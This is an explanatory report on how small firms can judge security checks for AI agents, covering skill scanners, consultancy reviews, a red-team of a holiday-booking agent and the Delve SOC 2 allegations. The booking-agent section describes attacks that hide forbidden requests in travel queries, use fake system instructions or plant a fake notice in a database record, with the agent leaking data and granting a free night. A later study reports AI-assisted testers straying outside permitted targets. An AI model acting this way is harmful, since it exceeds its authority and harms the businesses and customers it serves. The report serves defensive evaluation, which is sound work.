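To measure recall, researchers need a set of skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gathered 700 such skills for *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They used 560 to tune the tools and kept 140 (80 malicious and 60 harmless) for the final test. They tested a Microsoft tool for finding backdoors in ordinary software, Cisco's scanner, and a large collection of rules for YARA, a general pattern-matching program.

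Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills, a recall of 0.91, but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.55. YARA also caught 73 but flagged 49 harmless skills, while Microsoft's tool caught only 26 and flagged 17 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner did worse with a language model added, catching 68 malicious skills and flagging 40 harmless ones.

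The number of alerts also didn't reliably show whether a skill was malicious. YARA produced an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. OpenClaw gives a similar example from ClawHub, where SkillSpector reported 173 findings for a skill that ClawScan rated only suspicious.

The researchers then built a system that runs the skill. Claude Opus 4.8 tries it out for up to five minutes in a sandbox, using dummy data. It skips dangerous steps but records them, while other software logs file changes and network traffic. A group of language models then weighs the evidence. The researchers varied what these models received:

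| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and a record of the run | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

The record of the run helped most, since it raised the number of attacks caught and removed most of the false alarms. The system can still miss attacks, because one that activates only when given a real password won't be triggered in a five-minute trial with dummy data, and the researchers ran each skill only once.

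The Cisco result needs more caution. With only 60 harmless skills, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 67%. Many of the skills labelled harmless came from a curated list that nobody had checked for security. The language model added to Cisco's scanner, Qwen3:8B, was small, while the researchers' own system used a model about fifteen times larger for its main decisions. When Cisco's scanner ran without a language model, a skill counted as flagged if it triggered a single alert of any severity.

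Other tests of the same product gave very different results. Zhuang and colleagues ran several checkers on their 91 malicious and 50 harmless skill packages before letting any agent use them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 harmless ones.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Set-up | Recall | False-positive rate |
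|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model; any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | No language model; only high or critical alerts count | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | Larger language models; only high or critical alerts count | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No language model | 29% | 10% |
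| Guo and colleagues | With a language model | 93% | 37% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the threshold. Counting every alert flags nearly all the bad skills but also half the good ones, while counting only serious alerts misses most of the bad ones. No threshold makes the rules alone good at both catching bad skills and passing good ones. *SkillGate* (2026) tried all five severity thresholds on 1,500 harmless skills, and the best one still flagged 261 of them. Harmless skills often use the same vocabulary as attacks because they also install programs and handle passwords.

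The choice of test skills matters just as much. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious packages in *AgentTrap*. The researchers had built 81 of them and, for safety, redirected dangerous actions to inert addresses and mock targets, so an antivirus service had little to recognise. The researchers' own language-model checker caught 80 and flagged only two harmless packages, while the best checker from anyone else caught 50. Its score may be inflated, because its prompt and the attacks both drew on expert analysis of likely attacks. Guo and colleagues found that checkers ranked in almost the opposite order when they counted only malicious skills found in the wild.

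SkillFortify's results show how much a test set can inflate a checker's measured accuracy. The scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones, but a program had generated the harmless skills specifically to contain nothing bad. Bhardwaj says that real skills, which routinely run commands and use the network, would be "the sterner test". The scanner also missed all eight skills that exploited a name clash with another package, because nothing inside such a skill reveals the clash.

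Sanko and Tian (2026) found in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* that the question put to a language model mattered more than the choice of model. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote skill-vetter, a set of instructions for having a coding agent examine other skills. On one set of 150 harmless skills, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9. Improving a prompt takes little work, so these error rates could fall quickly.

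### What counts as a false alarm

Researchers also disagree about which flags are mistakes. The scanner in *SkillSecurer* (2026) flagged 45 of 130 skills that were probably harmless, a false-positive rate of 35% if every flag counts as a mistake. Human reviewers upheld 74 of the 87 findings behind those flags. The skills weren't attacks, but they had weaknesses that an attacker could use.

Xiong and Zhang set a similarly broad standard. Two people with security experience read 180 ClawHub skills and decided whether each raised a concern that deserved human review. They decided that 69 of them, or 38%, did. By that standard, about two thirds of the flags from ClawHub's language-model scanner were right, and the scanner caught 61% of the skills that deserved review. The reviewers would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample covered only skills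 that hadn't changed since March, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

A flag is therefore often right as a sign that someone should look, but it is less reliable as a sign of an attack, because attacks are rare.

### How many flags are right

Take 1,000 skills of which 5 are malicious, and a checker with the recall of 0.91 and false-positive rate of 0.55 that Truong-Le and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner. On average it flags:

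- 0.91 × 5 = 4.55 malicious skills
- 0.55 × 995 = 547.25 harmless skills

Only 4.55 of about 552 flags are right, or 0.8%. For every malicious skill it finds, the checker raises about 120 false alarms.

If 120 of the 1,000 skills are malicious instead, the checker flags 109.2 malicious skills and 484 harmless ones, and 18% of its flags are right. This percentage is higher because more of the skills are malicious, while the checker's error rates stay the same.

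The higher figure is close to Koi's count for ClawHub in early February, but most of the other evidence, including ClawHub's own verdicts in May, is closer to the lower one. An earlier survey, which Bhardwaj cites, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or fewer than 2 in 1,000. When Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157, they agreed that only 95 were malicious. Confirmed cases are a minimum, so 5 in 1,000 seems a reasonable guess for a marketplace that removes known attacks.

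Better checkers improve the odds, though less than their error rates might suggest:

| Checker and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 5 in 1,000 are bad | Flags that are right if 120 in 1,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, any alert (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 91% | 55% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Cisco with a larger language model (Yang and colleagues) | 95% | 18% | 2.6% | 42% |
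| skill-vetter, original instructions (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 6% | 7% | 67% |
| VirusTotal (Guo and colleagues) | 22% | 0.1% | 52% | 97% |

skill-vetter had the best overall balance in its test, and no marketplace in that study uses it. Even so, 93% of its flags would be wrong at the lower rate. VirusTotal's flags are far more trustworthy because it almost never flags a harmless skill, but it misses nearly four in five of the bad ones.

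### A flag in a shop with nobody to sort it

Suppose the shop's owner checks ten harmless skills with Cisco's scanner at its most sensitive setting. She should expect it to flag five or six of them, and the chance that all ten pass is about 0.03%. With skill-vetter's false-positive rate, that chance would be 52%.

A large company would give five or six alerts to a security analyst, who could probably clear most of them in an afternoon. The owner of a small business would have to decide for herself whether a line of code that reads a key and opens a network connection is theft or an ordinary login. She could pay a consultant to sort the alerts, but a consultant can just resell a scanner's output.

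As with ClawHub's Review label, the false alarms tend to involve the skills she needs most. Of the mistaken findings that Yang and colleagues examined, 36% concerned access to passwords, keys or local data, more than any other group. One checker blocked a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent its access key to the service that issued it.

People who maintain skills also have to deal with false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, which had 988 scanner findings, about six per skill. Eleven skills had a critical finding. Eight of the eleven named a key or password they needed, which the maintainers recognise as a regular source of false alarms. The maintainers publish a guide to sorting the findings, but nobody at the shop could write one.

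If the owner refuses every flagged skill, her agent can do very little. She is more likely to click past the warnings, probably including the one that is correct. The checker's high recall protects her only if she acts on its flags.

A clean result can be more useful to a small business owner than a flag. If 5 skills in 1,000 are malicious, Cisco's scanner at its most sensitive setting passes about 448 skills, of which fewer than one is malicious on average. The risk that a skill is malicious falls from 1 in 200 before the scan to about 1 in 1,000 if it passes. At the setting that counts only serious alerts and uses no language model, the scanner passes about 879 skills, including about three of the five malicious ones. The risk falls only to about 1 in 275, so a pass from a checker that raises few alerts adds little reassurance.

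### What checkers do well

Checkers are most reliable when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a file matches known malware. VirusTotal raised four false alarms on the 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench*, and it had caught most of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious in May. A small firm can reasonably treat a match with known malware as a reason not to install a skill, without asking anyone to interpret the result.

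Exposed credentials are also well suited to automated checking. Many keys have a recognisable format, so a program can search for them and then test whether they still work. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in public skills this way, including keys to paid AI services that a stranger could have used at the owner's expense. Nobody has to judge the author's intentions, because a working key in a public file is a mistake whoever put it there. The shop could run the same check on its own files before sharing them with a contractor.

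Automated checks are also fast and cheap enough to repeat. SkillFortify scanned 540 skills in 0.29 seconds on an ordinary workstation. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the average cost of checking a skill with a language model ranged from a small fraction of a cent to 55 cents. Using a language model to read the surrounding repositories for the whole *Context Matters* sample cost about $24. A shop can therefore scan every new version of a skill, which it could not afford to have a person do. Fixed patterns are especially useful for this because they produce the same result for the same files. If the label skill has passed for six months and a scan of an update flags a new web address, the owner can hold back the update and ask the publisher what changed.

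## Fixed-price reviews by small consultancies

The kitchen shop would probably hire a freelancer or a small consultancy at a fixed price to test its refund agent with white text in an email.

### What the sellers offer

The sellers' web pages are good evidence of what they offer and what it costs, though not of how well they do the work.

The cheapest of these reviews, the *AI Agent Security Mini-Audit*, costs $59. The buyer sends redacted screenshots, settings or a short demo of one workflow. Within about 48 hours, the seller returns a verdict (ship, fix first or stop), the five main risks and a list of fixes. The seller describes this as "not a full pentest", and a review of screenshots would reveal little about how the agent reacts to instructions hidden in white text. The seller also offers a free *AI Agent Security Checklist*, which ends with a list of what a paid report should add.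 The checklist is useful even without the paid report because it recommends human approval for refunds, spending caps and tests with hidden instructions.

Other sellers also use free or cheap work to find customers. The *AI Agent Security Audit Service*, a $1,000 review of one agent, starts with a free scanner that its seller calls "heuristic triage, not certification". In *AI security audits, red-teamed*, Zealynx offers three days of a senior auditor's time for $1,500 and credits that fee towards a full audit.

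Freelancers sell similar reviews on marketplaces such as Fiverr. One listing there, *I will conduct a comprehensive security audit of your ai agent system*, is priced by quote. Another, *I will pentest ai automation agent for prompt injection, jailbreak, data poisoning*, asks for access only to a test copy of the agent. This is prudent, but the test copy may lack the administrator key that makes the real agent dangerous.

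Consultancies charge more. In *AI Agent Security Review*, ActiveWizards offers to attack one agent and report what fails, and states that this is not a penetration test, a security audit or a certification. A page with the same title, apparently an earlier version, priced the work at $3,000 to $6,000 for five business days. SecureAgent's *The AI Security Gap Nobody's Staffed For* advertises an audit for $5,000 to $15,000 to firms with 50 to 500 employees.

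| Offer | Price | Signs of competence shown | Sample report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Security Mini-Audit* | $59 | Listings in software directories | Yes |
| *AI Agent Security Audit Service* | $1,000 | None | No |
| Fiverr, "comprehensive security audit" | By quote | Fiverr's own vetting; one named past client | No |
| ActiveWizards | Not shown; earlier $3,000–$6,000 | Its own testing system; other engineering projects | No |
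| SecureAgent | $5,000–$15,000 | Three anonymous testimonials | No |

None of these five offers mentions insurance or a recognised professional qualification. The sellers may have both, but a buyer would have to ask. The freelancer names KPMG as a client, but KPMG bought a website for a hacking contest in 2021, not a review of an agent.

### An agent built to be attacked

Clients rarely publish the results of such reviews, but the consulting firm Milliman did in *Securing AI agents* (2026), after building an agent and having the Israeli AI security company DeepKeep attack it.

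The agent helps people book holidays in Cornwall. A filter made of written instructions screens each message to keep the conversation on that subject. A supervising model then splits the request into tasks, sends them to tools such as a weather service and a hotel database, and combines the results into one answer. DeepKeep's testers could use only the agent's public interface. They ran automated attacks in bulk and handled the trickier conversations by hand.

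Many of the attacks hid a forbidden request inside a travel-related one. In a harmless example of Milliman's own, the agent refused to provide a recipe for boeuf bourguignon but supplied it when the user asked for a hotel-booking script that contained the recipe. Other attacks built up to the forbidden request over several messages or included a fake system instruction.

DeepKeep reported nine findings. The testers got the agent to insert fake records, add a column to the hotel database, reveal what looked like another customer's booking and confirm a free night for a guest who pleaded hardship. The agent also revealed the database query behind an answer after a polite follow-up question. A request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall set off so many tool calls that an outside service stopped responding. The milder findings were a weather report for the wrong region, code written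 on request and an invented horror story about locals and tourists.

The count of nine is a little high, because two findings both involve adding a column to the database. The findings fall into six of OWASP's ten categories, some of them loosely, although Milliman says in its summary that attackers could get past the filter across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy". For instance, Milliman files the code under "unexpected code execution", but the agent only wrote it. Milliman also doesn't report checking the database, and testers who see only the agent's replies can't tell whether it added a free night or only said it had.

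Milliman describes another attack that is harder to notice. The owner of the cheapest hotel in Newquay adds a fake official notice to the hotel's own database entry, stating that its competitors have lost their licences. When a customer later asks which hotels are available, the agent recommends only that one. The customer's message is innocent, so a filter on incoming messages would not catch the attack.

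Milliman recommends screening the user's message, checking each tool call against a list of permitted actions, inspecting the answer before it goes out, and monitoring everything. For the first step, it tested a firewall supplied by DeepKeep, the company that found the faults. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, but Milliman doesn't say how many attacks it used. A firewall at that point would not have screened the fake notice in the hotel record.

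A checker that reads files could have found some of these problems sooner. It might have reported that the booking agent could change the structure of the database, or that nothing limited the number of tool calls. It would have missed the fake notice, which a hotel owner could add after any scan. The agent's instructions already limited it to questions about travel in Cornwall, and only a conversation could show how easily a user could get round them.

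### Telling a real test from a superficial one

In February 2026 OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide meant to help buyers recognise "jailbreak-only" offerings. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and anyone can download hundreds of them.

According to Help Net Security's summary, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good vendors design attacks for the client's system, run them over several messages and can reproduce the results. A person verifies the serious findings, and the report explains how they could harm the business. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, claims of one-click testing or complete coverage, and scores that nobody can trace to evidence. For agents, the clearest warning sign is a vendor who examines only what the model writes and ignores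 the tools it uses. OWASP also advises buyers to ask how long the vendor keeps their data and whether other companies' models receive it.

Suppose the kitchen shop receives two proposals:

| | Proposal A, $1,200 | Proposal B, $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 standard jailbreaks typed into a chat window | 40 hostile customer emails written for this shop, some in several parts |
| What the tester examines | The agent's replies | Replies, refund commands and the balance of a test account |
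| Repetition | Each attack once | Each attack 20 times, with the success rate |
| Result | A score of 87 out of 100 | Logs of each successful attack, confirmed by a person |
| Coverage | "Complete" | A list of what the test leaves out |
| Customer data | Not mentioned | Invented orders; logs deleted after 90 days |

Proposal A has far more attacks, but none of them arrives by email, so it would never test the white text. It also tries each attack only once, even though a model can respond differently to the same message. If the white text works one time in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of catching it, while 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance.

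Proposal B could still miss the administrator key. The German testing firm usd makes a related criticism of the guide *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), arguing that a focus on AI red teaming is too narrow and that testers should examine the whole system, including permissions and the software around the model. It also objects to the prominence the guide gives automated tools. Because usd sells tests by human experts, it has a commercial interest in the second objection, but the first would apply to the shop regardless of who made it.

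OWASP's criteria are easiest to apply to a proposal, but a dishonest seller can use the same guide to write Proposal B and then do the work described in Proposal A. Buyers also have no settled standard for judging a tester's work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a lack of agreement on the scope, structure and assessment of such tests, and reports a concern that some of them are mostly for show.

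Longer checklists may not help much. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues studied developers reviewing code. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but also giving them a security checklist brought no significant improvement, even when it covered the vulnerabilities in the code. If the same is true of reviewing agents, a report that ticks off all ten OWASP categories is weak evidence of a careful search.

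### The older argument about penetration testing

Security professionals were applying Akerlof's lemons model to their own trade long before AI agents. Haroon Meer, of the security company Thinkst, did so in a conference talk published as *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012). He also thought that even good testers gave clients false confidence. One tester might get in through a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, another through reused passwords, and another through a deceptive email. Each would report a real problem but miss the other two. Because a test nearly always finds something, the client feels the money was well spent. When Meer asked friends in the industry how many unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a typical client's most valuable data, even after years of tests, almost all said one.

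The testing firm SensePost replied in *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012) that hardly anyone sold testing as a complete solution. It compared a test to a cholesterol measurement, which doesn't prevent heart attacks but helps a patient decide what to change. SensePost proposed threat modelling, in which the tester and client list everything that could go wrong, rank the items and test the most important ones. The shop's list would include the administrator key before anyone had sent a hostile email. This answers Meer's worry about coverage reasonably well but does less about the lemons problem, since the buyer still can't see how much care went into the list.

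*Buying Security*, a more recent guide by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, takes up Meer's argument and adds a survey of more than a hundred professionals who had together bought about 1,300 security assessments and sold more than 25,000. Buyers had more confidence than sellers in the quality of the average vendor. The guide's author trusts the sellers, who know the work better. Information asymmetry would produce this gap, but sellers also have a motive to think poorly of their competitors. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how many tests are bad.

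### Several testers on the same target

A better way to measure quality is to give the same system to several testers and compare what they find. Nobody appears to have published such a study of an AI agent, but there are two similar studies of ordinary computer networks.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university network of about 8,000 machines, and asked for at least ten hours of work. Together the testers found 49 distinct, valid vulnerabilities. Individual testers found between 3 and 13, so a client who hired only one would have learned of 6% to 27% of them. Most testers found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

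Every tester found at least one critical fault, so every report would have had some value. The network was so large that ten people could easily search different parts of it, so testers of a single refund agent would probably overlap more.

In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 people identical copies of a smaller network for eight hours. They paired participants with similar experience and let one person in each pair use a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model.

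| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of findings | 2 | 14 |
| Testers who reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Distinct findings across the group | 62 | 104 |
| Testers who strayed outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The AI assistant greatly improved the typical tester's results, so a consultancy that refuses to use AI may now be selling a worse test. But the assistant didn't replace skill. The highest individual score came from someone working without AI, and 16 findings, including one critical fault, came only from testers without AI. Testers who used the assistant also tended to follow similar attack paths.

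The last row of the table matters to a small firm because an AI-assisted tester who strays beyond the shop's agent could end up attacking the courier or the payment company, neither of which gave permission. The contract should name the permitted targets, and the buyer should ask how the tester enforces the limit. The risk depends heavily on who does the testing, since four participants accounted for 87% of the AI group's 505 out-of-scope actions.

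Results from automated testing tools also vary between runs. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), some set-ups raised fewer false alarms than others but missed more real vulnerabilities. With the tool Strix, the total number found rose substantially over three runs on the same targets, even though the tool kept no information between runs. A single run is therefore a poor guide to how much the tool can find.

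### What the reviewer gains

Many reviewers also sell repairs. SecureAgent charges $15,000 to $25,000 for a "security sprint" to fix critical findings, which is more than it charges for the audit. ActiveWizards sells repairs only to clients who have bought its assessment. Futureproof includes repairs in a fixed price, according to *Your AI apps have new attack surfaces*. Using one firm for both suits a business with nobody to make the repairs, but where repairs cost extra, the reviewer has an incentive to make each fault sound serious. Under Futureproof's fixed price, each extra finding means more work for the same money.

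The incentive reverses when the client mainly wants a document. The $59 review includes a short note that the buyer can reuse with customers. In *LLM Security & Prompt Injection Audit*, the freelancer Atul Chaudhari links each finding to obligations under the EU's AI Act, so that fixes "double as compliance evidence". A shop filling in a wholesaler's questionnaire has the same reason to prefer a lenient reviewer as it has to prefer a lenient certifier. Repeat business adds to the pressure on reviewers to be lenient. SecureAgent's managed service costs $5,000 to $10,000 a month, so losing a client over an unwelcome report would mean losing $60,000 to $120,000 a year in revenue. However, a reviewer who stays for years learns the client's systems, which has some value.

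In *Information Security as a Credence Good*, Ke, Hui and Yue analyse the incentive to exaggerate. In their model, one provider both diagnoses a client's risk and sells the protection. Only the provider knows whether the risk is high or low. The provider does best by charging everyone the same price and revealing nothing, because a client who knew her risk could choose a sensible level of protection for herself and would pay the provider less.

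An independent second diagnosis changes this if it is cheap enough. Suppose an attack would cost the shop $100,000, and its yearly chance of one is either 20% or 2%, with equal odds. Suppose also that blocking a share *q* of attacks costs the shop $25,000 × *q*². With no diagnosis, the owner plans for the average risk of 11%. The best she can do is to block 22% of attacks, which costs $1,210 and saves $2,420 in expected losses, for a net gain of $1,210. If she knows her risk, she does one of two things:

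- At high risk, she blocks 40% of attacks, for a net gain of $4,000.
- At low risk, she blocks 4% of attacks, for a net gain of $40.

The average of these is $2,020, so the diagnosis is worth $810 to her. An accurate second opinion would be well worth buying at $59, but not at $5,000. When second opinions are cheap enough, the provider in the model becomes honest, because a client who is told that her risk is high can check the claim and walk away if it is false.

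The model assumes that the second opinion is correct, which a small buyer can't verify. It also assumes that the provider reimburses the client's whole loss after an attack, which few consultancies would promise. The result fails when the provider connects its clients' systems, so that an attack on one harms the others. The provider then prefers to quote everyone the high price, even if second opinions are cheap. This matters for a shop that joins a managed service running many clients' agents on one platform.

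### What keeps reviewers honest

A recommendation is most useful when it comes from someone able to judge the work. Respondents to the tl;dr sec survey preferred recommendations from people they knew, but its guide *How to find potential vendors* warns that a client may be satisfied only because the tester missed problems and delivered a clean report. The guide also advises buyers to assume that a published sample report is better than the vendor's average, so any fault in it is a bad sign.

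The guide recommends giving more weight to the qualifications of the person who will do the work than to the firm's accreditation. It singles out practical exams, such as those from GIAC and Offensive Security, in which candidates have to carry out attacks. CREST, a British-based accreditation scheme, is a useful directory of firms, but the guide considers membership of such schemes a weak signal of quality. The exams were designed for testers of ordinary computer systems, and someone who has passed one may never have attacked an AI agent.

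Retests give the shop a result it can check. The $59 review includes one follow-up on the first fix within seven days. Even an owner who can't judge a report can see whether the tester's original email still triggers a refund. She could also deliberately leave a fault in the test copy, such as a missing daily refund cap, without telling the tester. If the report doesn't mention the missing cap, that is inexpensive evidence that the search may not have been thorough.

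### When the reviewer uses the same model

A consultant may have no financial tie to the shop beyond the fee and still share its agent's blind spots. If the shop's agent runs on Claude and the consultant uses Claude to read its logs, an email that fools one may fool the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) address this in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, where they propose to grade a reviewer's independence on three scales:

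| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What the reviewer's AI shares with the agent | How far the evidence can be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same firm | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the operator or provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate firm that the client pays | At most a cloud service | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed once sealed |
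| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays | No trained model, and a separate source of data | Records that the provider could not have fabricated either |

A review's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A consultancy hired by the shop gets 2 for control. If it won't say which model it uses, it gets at most 1 for shared components, and ordinary provider logs also get 1. The review therefore gets no more than 1 overall, however honest the consultant is.

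In one illustrative calculation, the agent misses 10% of faults, and so does the AI that checks it. If their mistakes were unrelated, the checker would catch 90% of what the agent missed. If 90% of the mistakes had a shared cause, it would catch only 9.9%. In the worst category, an outside firm using the agent's model family would find and report 8.9% of missed faults, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with unrelated technology and tamper-proof records.

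These results come from a model that assumes the 90%. The 51.6% falls to 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about how much the internal team's models differ. The calculation also leaves out anything that human reviewers find for themselves. Some evidence supports the general idea, because testers who shared an AI assistant in the study by Yu and colleagues followed similar paths, but nobody has measured the effect in reviews of agents.

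A shared model is a serious weakness if the consultant uses it to pick out suspicious replies from a thousand of the agent's. It matters less if the consultant uses it only to help write the hostile emails and then checks the test account's balance, because the balance shows whether a refund was paid.

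## Delve and the SOC 2 report

Anyone can sell a review of an AI agent, but only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 report, and other accountants inspect that firm's work every few years. If licensing prevents shallow reviews anywhere in this market, it should prevent them in SOC 2 reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that licensing had failed badly at Delve, a San Francisco company that helps start-ups obtain them. Delve denies the central claims.

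The kitchen shop's owner is more likely to read a SOC 2 report than to buy one. Suppose she stops running her own agent and rents one from a young software company. She asks how the company will protect her customers' emails, and it sends her its SOC 2 report.

### What the report contains

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for certified public accountants (CPAs), established the System and Organization Controls (SOC) family of reports in 2011. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' data, such as its rules on who can log in to which system. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is the default, and the company decides whether to add the others.

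As in any attestation, the company writes the description of its controls. The accountant has to design the tests and record the results herself, because those are the only independent evidence in the report.

A Type I report covers a single date, and a Type II report covers a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose the vendor promises to cut off departing employees' access within a day. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the accountant would check that the rule exists and looks adequate. The vendor could have written it the day before. For a Type II report covering January to June, she would pick some of the employees who left in that period and compare the date each one left with the date their access ended.

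Many companies buy a SOC 2 report because a customer demands one. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance platform Scytale hired billboards and an LED truck to tell founders that their prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it, according to *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026). Companies that buy for this reason have the usual incentive to prefer a lenient accountant.

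### How accountants check each other

Most state accountancy boards allow only licensed CPA firms to perform SOC 2 examinations, according to an AICPA alert described in Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. These firms also go through peer review, in which an outside accountant inspects their work.

The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) describes the peer review, which takes place every three years. The reviewer studies how the firm operates, then selects a sample of its jobs, emphasizing the riskier ones. If the firm does SOC 2 work, the sample must include some. The reviewer reads the working papers, interviews staff and rates the firm's quality system as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. Even a pass gives no assurance about any individual report.

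A new firm can also issue many reports before anyone reviews it. Its first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols (Rubbinaccio, 2026, *Who Audits the Auditors?*), so a firm that signs 500 reports a year could issue 750 by then. Review ratings are confidential by default, although many firms publish theirs.

### Platforms between client and accountant

Companies preparing for an examination used to send an accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance platforms are software companies that connect to a client's systems and collect much of this evidence automatically, which saves time for both clients and accountants. There are now dozens of these platforms. They dominate online search results for SOC 2, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, so many clients find a platform before they find an accountant.

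Most platforms aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the report. Some have built networks of accountants, often at small firms and sometimes with overseas operations, and send their customers to them. *SOC engagements*, another article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, describes how this can affect the accountant's independence. Some platforms sell a package that includes the examination and set the accountant's fee themselves, although the profession's code requires the accountant to set it. Contracts may also impose fixed deadlines, give the platform a right to observe the audit, or make the accountant pay for access to the evidence.

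| Arrangement | Who finds the accountant | Who sets the audit fee | Whose business the accountant risks by being strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The client | The accountant | One client's |
| Referral | The platform | The accountant | The client's and the platform's |
| Bundle | The platform | The platform, under some contracts | Mainly the platform's |

A company that hires its auditor directly already pays the person who audits it, but a platform can make the pressure to report favourably much worse. For example, an accountant might have 120 clients, 100 of whom came from one platform. If a client leaves over an unfavourable report, she loses one of her 120 fees. If the platform decides that she is too slow or too strict, she could lose five sixths of her business.

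### The allegations

Delve started in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025 on a promise to use AI to make companies compliant in days. By the time of the allegations, it claimed more than 1,700 customers. In *Delve*, the accuser, DeepDelver (2026), says they work for a former customer and compared notes with people at others.

According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $13,000, and dropped it to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The final price included certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, the testers would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the customer never received the test because Delve said an automated scan would be enough.

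The platform then presented forms already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. According to DeepDelver, Delve also marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. A public "trust page" listing the company's security measures was ready before anyone at the company had started work.

The broader allegations rest on a Delve spreadsheet, leaked in December 2025, that linked to customers' reports. DeepDelver analysed 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software and the same garbled description of cloud infrastructure appeared in 493 of them. In the remaining report, the customer had written its own description, but the controls and the accountant's conclusions matched those in the others.

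Searches for particular sentences show only that the reports shared a template, not that the audit work was copied. The test results are more damaging. All 259 Type II reports stated that the accountant could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, none of the companies had a security incident, lost a customer or significantly changed its key staff during the period. If each company had a 5% chance of a significant staff change, the chance of none among 259 would be about two in a million.

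DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained test results and a favourable opinion, although the customer had not yet supplied a description or a signature. The opinion proves little, because favourable opinions follow fairly standard wording, but the finished test results are much harder to explain. DeepDelver concludes from all this evidence that Delve wrote the accountants' conclusions and that accounting firms signed them without testing anything.

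### Delve's reply

Delve says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue SOC 2 reports. Its software collects evidence, gives auditors access to it and produces a draft for the customer to edit. Licensed, independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final report and opinion. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, whose firms also work with other platforms.

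Delve says the shared text is normal because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It also says that its report templates came from the auditors, and that the board minutes and policies are starting points that customers are responsible for correcting.

In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, said the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touched audits. He also said the evidence suggested that a malicious attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied its internal data and used the data in a smear campaign.

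Delve offered customers a free penetration test and a free repeat audit by an "AICPA-accredited" auditor. That phrase is a little misleading, since the Journal of Accountancy lists the similar phrase "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential. The states license accountants, and peer review inspects a firm without endorsing it.

The audit firm that DeepDelver links to most of the SOC 2 reports has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. The denial could mean only that neither company owns or controls the other, so it doesn't settle whether the firm signed the reports or tested anything.

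### What is proved, alleged and denied

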